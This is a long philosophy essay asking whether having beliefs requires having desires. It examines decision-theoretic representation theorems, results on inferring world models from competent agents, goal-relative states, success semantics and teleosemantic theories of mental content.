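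Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities because it considers only utilities that do not vary with the state of the world. Dry clothes, for example, must be worth the same on a wet day as on a fine one. Without this restriction, the other rows would predict the woman's choices just as well, even if her preferences met all of Savage's other conditions. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg doubt that such fixed utilities describe people correctly. Describing outcomes in more detail would not save the restriction, because an outcome such as "dry clothes in a downpour" cannot occur on a fine day, so it has no value to hold constant across wet and fine days.

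Ramsey's method does better here because its prizes are whole worlds. The woman has to say how a rainy day with the ticket compares with a dry day with the pencil, and her answer helps to settle how utilities in the two kinds of weather compare. But an interpreter can't let her choose the weather, so her choices no longer suffice, and the evidence for this comparison is what she says or feels about the two days.

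Even a complete ranking of propositions does not always fix her degrees of belief, as Bolker showed for Jeffrey's theory. Suppose the scale is set so that learning something she was already certain of has a value of 0. The same ranking can then fit a second set of probabilities and values, found by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + cU, where U is its value and c is a chosen number, and dividing its value by the same amount. For example, suppose she gives rain and a dry day a probability of 0.5 each, with values of −1 and +1. If c is 0.6, the probability of rain becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and its value becomes −2.5. The probability of a dry day becomes 0.8 and its value 0.625. She still prefers a dry day, and the average value is still 0. As before, the probability is multiplied by k and the value is divided by k, but k now depends on the proposition's original value.

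The choice of c is limited because 1 + cU must stay above zero for every proposition. If things could get both better and worse for her without limit, c could only be 0 and her probabilities would be unique. But it would be odd if what she thinks about tomorrow's weather depended on whether her capacity for joy and misery had a limit.

The table is a problem for anyone who identifies belief with choice. They could say that the three rows describe the same state of mind in different notations, but the woman expects rain in the top row and a dry day in the bottom row. They could instead follow Dennett on tied interpretations and say that there is no fact about which row is right, but that seems a poor description of someone who has just looked at a black sky and said "it's going to pour".

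### Being representable as a believer

Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if the numbers were unique, they still need not be her degrees of belief. They reject the view that representation theorems explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. Their example is a cash machine, which can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one.

In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then acquires the degrees of belief and utilities of his enemy Moriarty while somehow keeping his own old preferences. His preferences no longer follow from what he believes and wants. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, because it derives them from his preferences alone.

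The numbers need not even be probabilities. Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that people maximise expected utility. For example, someone might have a confidence of 0.64 in rain and 0.04 in a dry day, and take the square root of each number before weighing her options. She would make the same choices as someone with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

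Inferring beliefs from choices requires a further assumption to connect them. Meacham and Weisberg think that an assumption about how people actually behave would be unjustified, and that any other kind would make the resulting account of belief uninteresting. People do not seem to maximise expected utility. Some drive three miles further to save ten cents a gallon, and spend more on the extra petrol than they save. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A defender could count the pleasure of a bargain as part of these people's utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that utility then becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", which is not what people ordinarily mean by desire.

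They also ask why preference should have such a privileged role when belief is also connected to things like emotion, perception and memory. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off their desk. If we went by that choice alone, we would conclude that they think the insect is dangerous.

A functionalist can accept most of this, since choice is only one of the causes and effects that make a state a belief. Evidence is another, and it can help decide between the degrees of belief in the table. If the woman has just seen a black sky, and her state is one that such evidence typically produces, it is more likely to be a 0.8 degree of belief in rain than a 0.2. Lewis's interpreter uses Karl's history in the same way. The cash machine responds to cards and key presses, but its states lack nearly all the other causes and effects of a teller's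 beliefs. The functionalist may also doubt that Holmes could have Moriarty's beliefs if those beliefs had no tendency, over any length of time, to change his preferences.

I think this is a good reply, but it weakens the case for using Ramsey's method to show that belief requires desire. The functionalist now relies on evidence to separate belief from desire, and a state's dependence on evidence does not obviously require wanting anything. Someone could hold that belief needs its links to both evidence and desire, but the theorems don't show this. The mathematics of degrees of belief also doesn't have to start from preferences. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes James Joyce's argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because this brings them closer to the truth. Joyce's argument makes no connection with action, and Easwaran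 would like to start from it and bring in preferences afterwards.

### Reading a world model from an agent's behaviour

An interpreter who already knows an agent's goals has an easier task than Ramsey's. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at pursuing a wide range of goals, we can infer from its behaviour how its environment works.

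Their environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and never acts at random. It receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state eventually, or a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. From the agent's policy, which is the rule that determines its action for each goal and history, one can then calculate every transition probability P with an error of at most

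√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens 80% of the time and an agent that is only half as successful as it could be, the error is at most 0.08 for goals up to a depth of 101 and at most 0.04 at a depth of 401. Richens and colleagues call the complete set of these estimates a *world model*. It can leave out very rare events, because for a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the same agent's error at a depth of 401 can be about 0.003, more than the probability itself.

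For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on eight pushes out of ten. We give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a green button and have it open more than k times. Because the goal fixes the number of pushes, the robot can only bet on what the door will do. If k is 7, the green option has a 68% chance of success, so a perfectly competent robot presses green. If k is 8, the red option has a 62% chance, so it presses red. From the switch at 8, we can infer that the door opens about eight times in ten. A less competent robot might switch a little early or late, so the estimate has some error. We can recover the whole model by repeating this test for every state, action and result.

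This is much like Savage's comparison between rain and a train strike. The researchers avoid the problem in the umbrella table by stipulating that the robot is trying to succeed and that success by either route counts equally. If the robot liked pressing red buttons for their own sake, its choice would change at the wrong point. Richens and colleagues also assume competence in the actual environment, so they recover how the door behaves. Savage's theorem recovers at most what an agent seems to think, and the researchers note that one can assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random.

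Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose two buttons are equally good at turning on a lamp. An agent that only ever has to turn it on at the next step can press either and be perfectly competent, whether the buttons work 10% or 90% of the time. Its choices can show that one button is at least as good as the other, but they put no limits on how often either works. Savage could derive probabilities from one-step choices only because he asked for a ranking of every conceivable act, whereas a policy gives only the action the agent takes.

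They tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the models recovered from agents that had learned from 500 random steps had an average error of about 0.16, which fell to 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000 steps. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment shows only that one can recover a model from behaviour. The proof is the only support for the further claim that an agent built without a model acquires one anyway.

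The theorem establishes that competence at many goals is sufficient for having a world model, but not that it is necessary. Richens and colleagues say that an agent could learn a world model and still fail their test, for instance because it plans badly. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that only predicts and has no goals, though such a system could still return 0.8 when given a description of the door. The theorem therefore doesn't show that representing the world requires goals.

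It is also not clear that the agent has anything like a belief about the door. The proof shows that the policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass the test as well as a planner would, but it would be no more impressive than Block's lookup machine.

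Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random and that cannot fully see which state they are in, provided δ is below one half. He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not act at random. We could offer the robot a choice between having the door stick on the first push and having it open on each of the first r pushes. If the door opens 80% of the time, a perfectly competent robot chooses the run of openings when r is 7, because the run has about a 21% chance and sticking has a 20% chance. When r is 8, it chooses the door sticking on the first push. Those two choices place the probability that the door opens between about 0.797 and 0.812.

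When the result is extended to agents that only partly observe their environment, what a competent agent must represent depends on what its goals are about. If the goals concern states the agent cannot see, it needs the right transition probabilities to choose well, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes says that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals are about what the agent observes, the result no longer holds, and an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

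### States that depend on the goal

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and define the agent's states in terms of its goal. In standard reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the states of the world and then adds a reward that measures how good they are. Amir and colleagues think that states and rewards arise together in living agents. For example, someone crossing a busy road has to track the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road has to notice which cars are free taxis. They take inspiration from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking.

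They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a preference ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, end or purpose) if the agent is indifferent between them. An earlier paper on the same framework, *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), formalizes this by using the goal to divide all distributions into sets of equally desirable ones, which are the agent's states.

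Amir and colleagues' main example is a walk to a park by one of six routes. If you only want to reach the park, the six routes are equally good and form a single telic state. If you also want a coffee on the way, they split into two states, those that pass your favourite café and those that don't, even though the streets are the same. Amir and colleagues say that agents construct these states rather than discover them, and that more evidence doesn't necessarily make an agent more certain which state it is in.

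This seems to conflict with Richens and colleagues, who recover a single model of the environment whatever the agent is currently trying to do. The difference is mostly in the number of goals, since an agent that has to be ready for enough different goals can ignore very little. A walker who only ever wants to reach the park can ignore the café, but one who might later want coffee, a chemist or a quiet street has to keep track of all three.

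Taken at face value, the definition implies that someone with no preferences has only one telic state, since she would be indifferent between all possible experiences. But she could still represent her surroundings. When the walker starts wanting coffee, she can sort the routes into two groups only if she can already tell which ones pass the café. Amir and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquires one. A woman who didn't care where she walked could have the same model and know where the café was.

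## Content as the condition under which action succeeds

A woman who doesn't care where she walks can know where the café is only if one of her states is about the café. Defenders of success semantics think a state is about something because of how it helps, or would help, someone get what they want. If they are right, even this woman's knowledge of where the café is depends on desire.

### From a chicken to a principle

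In his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey imagines a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences with them. We could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. Its behaviour counts as a belief about poison, rather than colour or hairiness, because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken misses food it could have eaten. More generally, Ramsey suggests that we might call any actions "for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" a belief that p, which is true if the actions are useful.

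For Ramsey, to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is just to say that Caesar was murdered, so his view is not that truth is whatever works. Usefulness matters earlier, when we settle what the chicken believes. He claimed little for the chicken example. He thought an exact analysis would be very difficult and turned at once to beliefs that people express in words.

In 1990 Jamie Whyte applied the idea to every belief. For him a belief is a state that combines with a desire to cause an action, whereas the chicken's belief was simply its behaviour. Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012) quotes Whyte's principle that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that any action the belief and a desire would together cause will fulfil that desire.

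Suppose the woman is in some state B, and we want to know what B is about. She wants her garden watered without doing any work, and B leads her to leave the hose in the shed. She wants the water butt full, and B leads her to drag it under the gutter. Both actions get her what she wants if it rains. The word "any" matters because one desire may tell us very little. B also joins with her wish to stay dry and sends her out with an umbrella, but she will stay dry in sunshine too. We have to look across her desires to find that rain is what B's actions need. (We also have to choose the least demanding condition, since rain on a Tuesday would guarantee success as well.)

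Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that a belief's truth condition stays the same while the goals vary. This helps the account deal with false beliefs that are useful for some goals. A soldier who wrongly believes that he won't be hurt may fight better because of it, but the same belief will mislead him when he decides whether to make a will. An action based on a false belief can also succeed by luck. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, imagines someone who thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, and who catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte answers that *all* the actions a belief could cause will succeed only if the belief is true, even if one of them would have succeeded anyway.

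### What makes a desire a desire for chocolate

Whyte's principle explains what beliefs are about in terms of fulfilled desires. But a desire can be fulfilled only if it is a desire *for* something, so the theory seems to explain one kind of content by assuming another. We could use Stalnaker's definition of desire, but it mentions belief, so each kind of content would depend on the other. The two definitions together also wouldn't settle what the woman believes, because we could credit her with a quite different belief about the weather and adjust her desires to fit.

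In a paper of 1991, Whyte looked for some *basic* desires whose content doesn't depend on belief. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs his account. A state is a basic desire for chocolate if:

- it causes some action, such as going to the fridge;
- the action leads to getting chocolate;
- getting chocolate makes the state go away; and
- its going away like this makes the state more likely to cause the same action in future.

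Every item on the list is about causes and effects, and none mentions content. The last item is included because a desire can end without being fulfilled. A glass of sour milk may end a desire for food, but it won't encourage anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry.

Once we know what the basic desires are for, we can use Whyte's principle to work out the contents of the beliefs that combine with them, and then use those beliefs to work out the contents of other desires. Whyte needs this last step for cases like a desire to be cremated, which can't go away as a result of being fulfilled because the person who had it is already dead.

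Imitation chocolate is a problem for this account. If it tastes and smells right, it will make the desire go away and strengthen the habit of visiting the fridge, even in someone who wants only real chocolate. Whyte therefore counted only what would keep having these effects however much the person's senses improved. But an improvement that let her tell cocoa from a substitute seems relevant, while one that let her tell one subatomic particle from another doesn't, and it is hard to explain the difference without saying that she wants chocolate.

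Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics* (2017) avoids this by starting with desires for one's own experiences, such as the *taste* of chocolate. The taste satisfies this desire whether or not the chocolate is real, and whether or not the person has any belief about it. He then works up in levels, where the desires at each level explain the beliefs at that level, and those beliefs explain the desires at the next.

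The levels also seem to help with a problem Chandler found in Whyte's procedure. Whyte's principle covers *any* desire, so to get a belief's content we need to know the content of every desire it could combine with, including those whose content the belief was supposed to provide. If each belief needs only the desires at its own level, the procedure can get started, but the lowest beliefs are then crude. If all she wants is the taste of chocolate, the belief that leads her to the fridge is true as long as something in there has that taste.

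### Obstacles nobody thought of

Most actions depend on several beliefs at once. The woman's umbrella will help only if she is also right about where she left it. Defenders of the theory therefore work out each belief's content by comparing actions, much as one solves simultaneous equations. Her belief about rain combines with a belief about the umbrella in one action and with a belief about the gutter in another. Its content is the condition it contributes to the success of both actions.

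In 1994 Robert Brandom raised a difficulty that this does not address. Suppose everything the woman believes is true, but a gust turns her umbrella inside out. She gets wet although she made no mistake, because she never thought about gusts. John Perry had made a similar point about reaching for a glass of water. The same movement on the moon might send the water all over your face, but it would be odd to say that everyone who takes a drink on Earth has a belief about gravity. We can always think of another obstacle, so we could never finish listing the beliefs the woman would need.

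Whyte credits her with one extra belief, that nothing will get in the way. Nanay objects that if this is just the belief she needs before she will act, it need only be that the umbrella has a chance of keeping her dry, which can be true even if she gets soaked. If it is instead defined as whatever belief would make success certain when added to her others, then true beliefs guarantee success only because of the definition. González de Prado Salas thinks this second objection is too hasty, since we could still learn what the belief about rain contributes by comparing several actions.

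Dokic and Engel's answer starts from knowledge. If you look out of the window and see that it is raining, you are in a position to know that your eyes are working, even though you didn't check them first and may never think about it. They call this *implicit* knowledge, because your experience would justify the belief if you formed it. They think the same holds for action. Someone who raises a glass is thereby in a position to know that nobody glued it to the table. So an agent needs only the means of forming justified beliefs whose truth would guarantee success, and doesn't have to go through a list of obstacles beforehand.

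This is plausible for people who succeed, but the problem for Whyte's principle was people who fail. To save the principle, Dokic and Engel need to show that the woman whose umbrella blew inside out had a false belief. González de Prado Salas objects that they can't, because a belief is implicit in their sense only if her experience of acting would justify it, and getting soaked doesn't justify the belief that there was no gust.

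### Half-beliefs and idle beliefs

Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 may stay at home to avoid a wet picnic. She avoids one whether or not it rains, so her success doesn't reveal what she half believes. Tang (2014), in *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, describes a more awkward case. Ida half believes something, and she can take a bet that pays her $500 if it is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her half-belief may well lead her to accept, and that action succeeds if what she half believes is false. The principle therefore seems to give her state the opposite of its real content.

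Dokic and Engel follow Whyte in replying that the principle applies to full beliefs. The content of a half-belief is whatever would guarantee the success of the actions it would cause if it were a full belief, and someone who was fully convinced would expect to gain nothing from Ida's bet. They add that we must know what a belief is a belief in before we can assign it a degree. Tang argues that the reply is unsatisfactory. One weakness is that it works only if we can tell which full belief Ida's state would become. This is easy for the weather program, because its figure can rise to 1, but a person's hunch has no such scale. If we identify that full belief as the one with the same content, we assume what the theory was meant to explain.

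Some beliefs never lead to any action. Most people who believe that Caesar was murdered will never do anything about it. The reply is that content depends on the actions a belief *would* cause. Ramsey noted that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances, and the woman might one day be asked about Caesar in a quiz. But she wins the quiz if her answer matches the quizmaster's card, even if the card is wrong. She would need a desire whose satisfaction depends on what really happened to Caesar, such as a desire to tell her daughter the truth. That desire is very different from wanting the taste of chocolate, and Shojaeenejad would need many levels to get from one to the other.

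Simon Blackburn explains the content of rarely used beliefs by first explaining their parts. In the passage that González de Prado Salas quotes, a mental name refers to a thing if, when actions based on beliefs containing that name succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about the thing. The name "Caesar" might then get its reference from students who go to the library for Caesar's memoirs and find them, and the idea of murder might get its content from people who lock their doors. The belief that Caesar was murdered could therefore have content even if nobody acted on it.

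### Asking less of true beliefs

Blackburn also gives up the claim that truth guarantees success. He holds only that non-accidental success requires truth. A gust of wind is therefore not a counterexample, because his view allows the woman to be right about the rain and still get wet. He claims that when her water butt fills, this is partly because it rained.

Nanay retreats further, applying the theory only to the immediate mental antecedents of action, which he calls *pragmatic representations*. To pick up an apple, you must represent where it is, how big it is and roughly what it weighs. He argues that these representations are not beliefs, using a demonstration from science museums. Visitors wearing goggles that shift everything to the left throw a basketball at a basket. They miss at first and then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the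 old throw. Nanay says that during this relearning their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same, but the representation that guides the throw changes. He claims that getting such a representation right makes success more likely, whatever else is in the person's mind, though not certain, since the apple might still explode.

González de Prado Salas tests Nanay's proposal on a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is where the frog represents it as being. But a frog in the northern hemisphere is also more likely to succeed if the fly is in the northern hemisphere, since otherwise it has no chance. It is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of the target than if the fly is not in that spot, because the tongue might stray a little, and a fly that isn't in that spot could be anywhere in the universe. So the proposal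 allows too many candidates for the content. Nanay could choose whichever condition raises the chance of success most, but that condition would also rule out gusts of wind and falling leaves, which brings back Brandom's endless list.

The same list is also a problem for the method of comparing actions. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She can use it to cook pasta or to calibrate a thermometer at 100°C. If the pasta is rotten, the cooking fails but the calibration succeeds. If the water is very salty, the calibration fails but the pasta is fine. By comparing the two actions, we can exclude the freshness of the pasta and the saltiness of the water from the content of her belief. But low air pressure spoils both actions, and so does knocking the pot over. Further actions might exclude these too, but she is disposed to do only so many things with boiling water, and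 any obstacle common to all of them can't be excluded from the content. González de Prado Salas thinks the problem is especially bad for young children and animals, because they can do so little with each representation.

Blackburn could answer that low pressure is only a background condition, which a good explanation of the cook's success would leave out. González de Prado Salas replies, without claiming to have refuted Blackburn, that what an explanation should mention depends on who is asking.

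His argument seems most damaging to anyone who wants exact contents. A defender of the theory can accept that a frog's state is a little indefinite in what it is about, but will find it much harder to accept that the cook's belief is partly about nobody knocking the pot over. Some philosophers hope to remove these extra conditions by appealing to what a mechanism evolved to do, but González de Prado Salas suspects that they will face the same problem.

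### A state with no desire to serve

If Whyte's theory is true, the unconnected weather program's 0.8 is not about rain, or at least has no content of the kind the theory describes, because the program has no desire that could combine with the 0.8 to cause action. What the program runs on doesn't matter, since the theory defines belief by its causes and effects, and the same belief could exist in a human cortex, an octopus's ganglia or silicon.

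The 0.8 would guide action if the program had a motor, but its content would then depend on which motor. The householder's motor closes the shutters when the figure passes 0.7, which is worth doing if it rains. If the householder had instead used the program to open a skylight at the same threshold, to air the room without soaking the carpets, the action would succeed only in dry weather. By Whyte's principle, the same 0.8 would then mean that it was going to stay dry. A connection that somebody might make one day can't settle which of these the 0.8 means now. The case for content is stronger for the woman who has lost all her desires, because her state may still be disposed to combine in one particular way with a wish to stay dry, if she ever had that wish again.

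The shutter system has a motor, but its threshold isn't a basic desire by Whyte's test, because nothing makes the threshold go away and no success strengthens it. A controller might pass if it had an alarm that turned on when the carpet was damp and turned off when the carpet dried, and if it became more likely to repeat whatever it did just before the alarm turned off. That alarm would have all four features on Chandler's list. Shojaeenejad's version is harder to apply, because his examples of immediate desires are for tastes, pleasures and relief from pain. The controller would need to feel something if the foundation has to consist of experiences, but a dry reading on its sensor may be enough if any internal state will do.

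Ramsey's chicken doesn't obviously need a desire. Ramsey wrote of actions being *useful*, and avoiding poison is useful to a chicken whether or not it wants to avoid it. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* groups Ramsey and Blackburn with Ruth Millikan, who relies on biological functions, because all three define content partly by successful behaviour. The paper argues that content can explain success only if the two are linked this way. It defends such theories against Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that content tied so closely to success cannot explain it.

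The basic argument requires some standard by which behaviour succeeds or fails, and a desire is only one source of such a standard. Having more standards lets us specify contents more precisely. The chicken has only one way of avoiding one kind of caterpillar, which isn't enough to distinguish "poisonous" from "bad to eat". The woman has many desires, so we can separate rain from most of what usually comes with it. A system without desires could therefore have states with rough contents, provided that something else made its behaviour a success or a failure.

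The conclusion that nothing has beliefs without desires depends on Whyte's version, which covers every belief and mentions desires explicitly. Ramsey offered his suggestion for beliefs like the chicken's, not for those that people put into words, and Nanay's theory isn't about beliefs. But Brandom's objection damages Whyte's version most, because that version requires true beliefs to guarantee success.

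## Content fixed by biological or learned function

Teleosemantics, which ties content to functions, offers a standard of success for creatures like Ramsey's chicken that may have no desires. Most of its defenders explain functions by history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Natural selection kept hearts for that reason, so pumping is their function.

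### How a state can be wrong

A simpler theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't account for error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Cats and small foxes have now both caused her state, so on this theory it represents cats or small foxes, and she has made no mistake. If she later takes a handbag for a cat, the state will represent handbags too, so that won't count as a mistake either.

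Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Causes also come in chains. A dog affects the brain through reflected light and a pattern on the retina. Landau and Keren point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that causation alone doesn't explain why the resulting state is about the dog and not the light.

Functions make error possible because a thing can fail to perform its function. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. Similarly, if Joan's state has the function of fitting her behaviour to cats, it is in error when a fox triggers it.

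A signal can keep its meaning even if most of its uses are mistaken. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) discusses vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes cause most eagle calls (Papineau doesn't claim that they do). A needless glance does a monkey little harm, while missing an eagle may kill it, so natural selection could favour monkeys that call on slight evidence. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up benefits the monkeys only when there is an eagle. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although nearly all sperm die without doing so.

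An obvious objection is that evolution selects for survival, not truth. Some false beliefs may be useful because they are false. If most people overestimate their own social standing, the mistake may stop them from hiding away. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help both with hearing and with losing heat. One function is to keep the person's spirits up. The other is to guide action towards whatever the person currently wants, and for that the belief has to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because he wrongly believes that everyone admires him won't get the money. Papineau holds that only the guiding function fixes the belief's content. That seems reasonable, since beliefs in general have this function and few have the other. But this function is defined in terms of what the believer wants, so the account of human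 belief again depends on desire.

### What the frog's state means

A frog shoots its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. In a pond these are often flies, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a pellet that somebody flicks past. Is the frog wrong about the pellet, or right that something small and dark is moving?

Fodor used the example of a frog snapping at flies to argue that functions can't settle what a state means. Suppose that all the small, dark, moving things in the pond are flies. If snapping at flies was good for frogs, then snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally good for them, and we can describe the function either way. The usual reply is that flies fed the frogs and darkness didn't, just as hearts helped by pumping blood, not by making noise. This reply doesn't settle the question, because ancestral frogs got their food *by* responding to small,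 dark, moving things, so the response and the meal both helped to preserve the snapping mechanism.

Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at whatever uses the state, which she calls the *consumer*, rather than whatever makes it, the *producer*. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. On her view, the state represents the condition that had to hold for ancestral tongue mechanisms to help frogs survive in the way they did. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means that there is frog food at that place and time, and the pellet makes it false. Millikan distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it, so the state can represent food even though the frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value. She asks how else a tortoise could think that there is food in some direction, since nobody can see that a thing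 is nutritious.

The problem raised by the gust that blew the woman's umbrella inside out also arises for Millikan's theory. To benefit from a fly, a frog needs oxygen and gravity, but it also needs the fly to be free of infection and no crow to be standing nearby. Millikan's interpreters can exclude oxygen and gravity from the state's content because they are present whether or not the frog is in that state. Karen Neander objected that the theory still seems to give the state the content "food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by", and so on. Millikan answers that the state could mean this only if the frog's eyes responded to something that carried information about infections and crows. It is not clear how far this helps, because if most flies are healthy, a dark moving speck is some evidence of a healthy fly, much as it is some evidence of food.

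Papineau's earlier work first identifies a desire's content as the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured that type of desire. He then derives the contents of beliefs from those of desires, much as Whyte does, but uses functions where Whyte uses basic desires. This account doesn't apply to frogs, which seem to have no desires. Papineau cites physiological evidence that one channel of visual information guides a frog's snapping, another guides it round obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the frog's visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. The frog has no central place where something like a belief could help satisfy something like a desire.

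He once doubted that the states of such simple creatures had definite contents. By 2016 he thought they did, because parts of a body have *specific* functions. The heart helps to carry oxygen round the body and keep the animal alive, but its specific function is to pump blood, since it is still working properly if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. The frog's prey-catching system has performed its function once it catches an insect, even if the frog then can't swallow or digest it. The state that guides the system therefore means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction, not "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients".

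Neander disagrees with both of them about the pellet, because she looks at what the producer has the function of responding to. Natural selection could favour a visual system only for things that visual systems did, and frogs' visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things, never to nutritional value or to whether something was a fly. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Frogs can still misrepresent things, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander adds that the state is about the object rather than the light that reaches the eye, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. She thinks her answer also suits the science of vision, in which the brain first represents an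 object's visible features and works out the rest from those.

Fred Dretske also starts from what a state tracks. For him, a state *indicates* something if, in the relevant circumstances, the state never occurs without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a doorbell, which indicates that someone is at the door until people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them. Because a state cannot indicate something false, Dretske holds that it represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which it may fail to do. In the version most relevant here, the function comes from learning. When an animal's state indicates food and leads to a movement that is rewarded, learning gives the state the role of causing that movement because it indicates food.

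A frog doesn't have to learn to snap, so Dretske would deny that the state that triggers its snapping has the kind of content that explains behaviour, whatever else it may represent. He had earlier set a stronger requirement, that any creature with definite contents be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Fodor doubted that Dretske's strict kind of indication would occur often enough. For a learned state to represent food, it must never occur without food during learning, but it must be able to occur without it afterwards, or the animal could never make an error.

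Nicholas Shea holds that functions can come from natural selection, learning, design, or the way an effect has helped the system itself to persist. The system must also reach its result in varied circumstances and from more than one kind of input. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light barely meets this condition, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. The system's internal parts must also carry information about the surroundings or share their structure, as a map does. Shea's way of fixing content resembles Millikan's and Papineau's, which suggests that he would take the frog's state to be about food or flies.

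Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposed solutions is convincing. Some philosophers, including Dennett, think that the frog's state may have no exact content and that this is not a problem. The dispute matters less than it might seem for whether belief requires goals, because Millikan, Papineau and Neander all credit the frog with a state that can be true or false, and none of them bases this on the frog wanting anything.

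### Functions without desires

Dretske discussed marine bacteria that do badly in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north, which draws them down into mud with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The bar magnet seems to mislead them, though nobody thinks that a bacterium wants to be in the mud or has decided to go there.

Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing represents something, and Shea's implies that many plants and bacteria do. If either theory is right, content requires functions but not desires. Selection doesn't require desires either, because natural selection involves no intentions, and neither do the kinds of learning that strengthen whatever has worked before. This supports the claim that content depends on functions, but not the claim that belief requires desires.

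Tyler Burge rejects the theories because of the bacteria. He thinks we should ascribe representations only where they help give a distinctively psychological explanation, and that in a bacterium they add nothing to the biological one. Shea and Artiga reply that representations do explain something even in simple creatures. Peter Schulte would instead accept Burge's test, which is whether an animal's senses compensate for changing conditions, for instance by registering an object as the same size at different distances. A creature could pass this test without wanting anything, so even Burge's stricter standard allows a creature to represent the world without desire.

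A historical theory can also explain the case of the woman who lost all her desires. Her expectation of rain no longer leads her to do anything, but on this theory it keeps its function, as a diseased gland does, so it can still be about rain. According to Papineau, the function is to guide action towards what a person wants, and her expectation can have that function even though she wants nothing.

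Desires do seem to make contents more exact. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in a valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state triggered by red things, and a liking for that state. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. Neander can say that the state means "red", but Millikan has to say that it means "fewer snorf this way", because seeing red did not itself help the kimu. Pietroski finds Millikan's reading incredible, because the kimu would also head for a red flag planted among the snorf.

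Papineau defends the output-based reading for kimu that use the state only to get away from the valley. If the state also helped them to find apples and avoid blood, he would agree that it represented red, because all those uses would have redness in common. Success semantics applies the same method to the woman's umbrella, hose and water butt.

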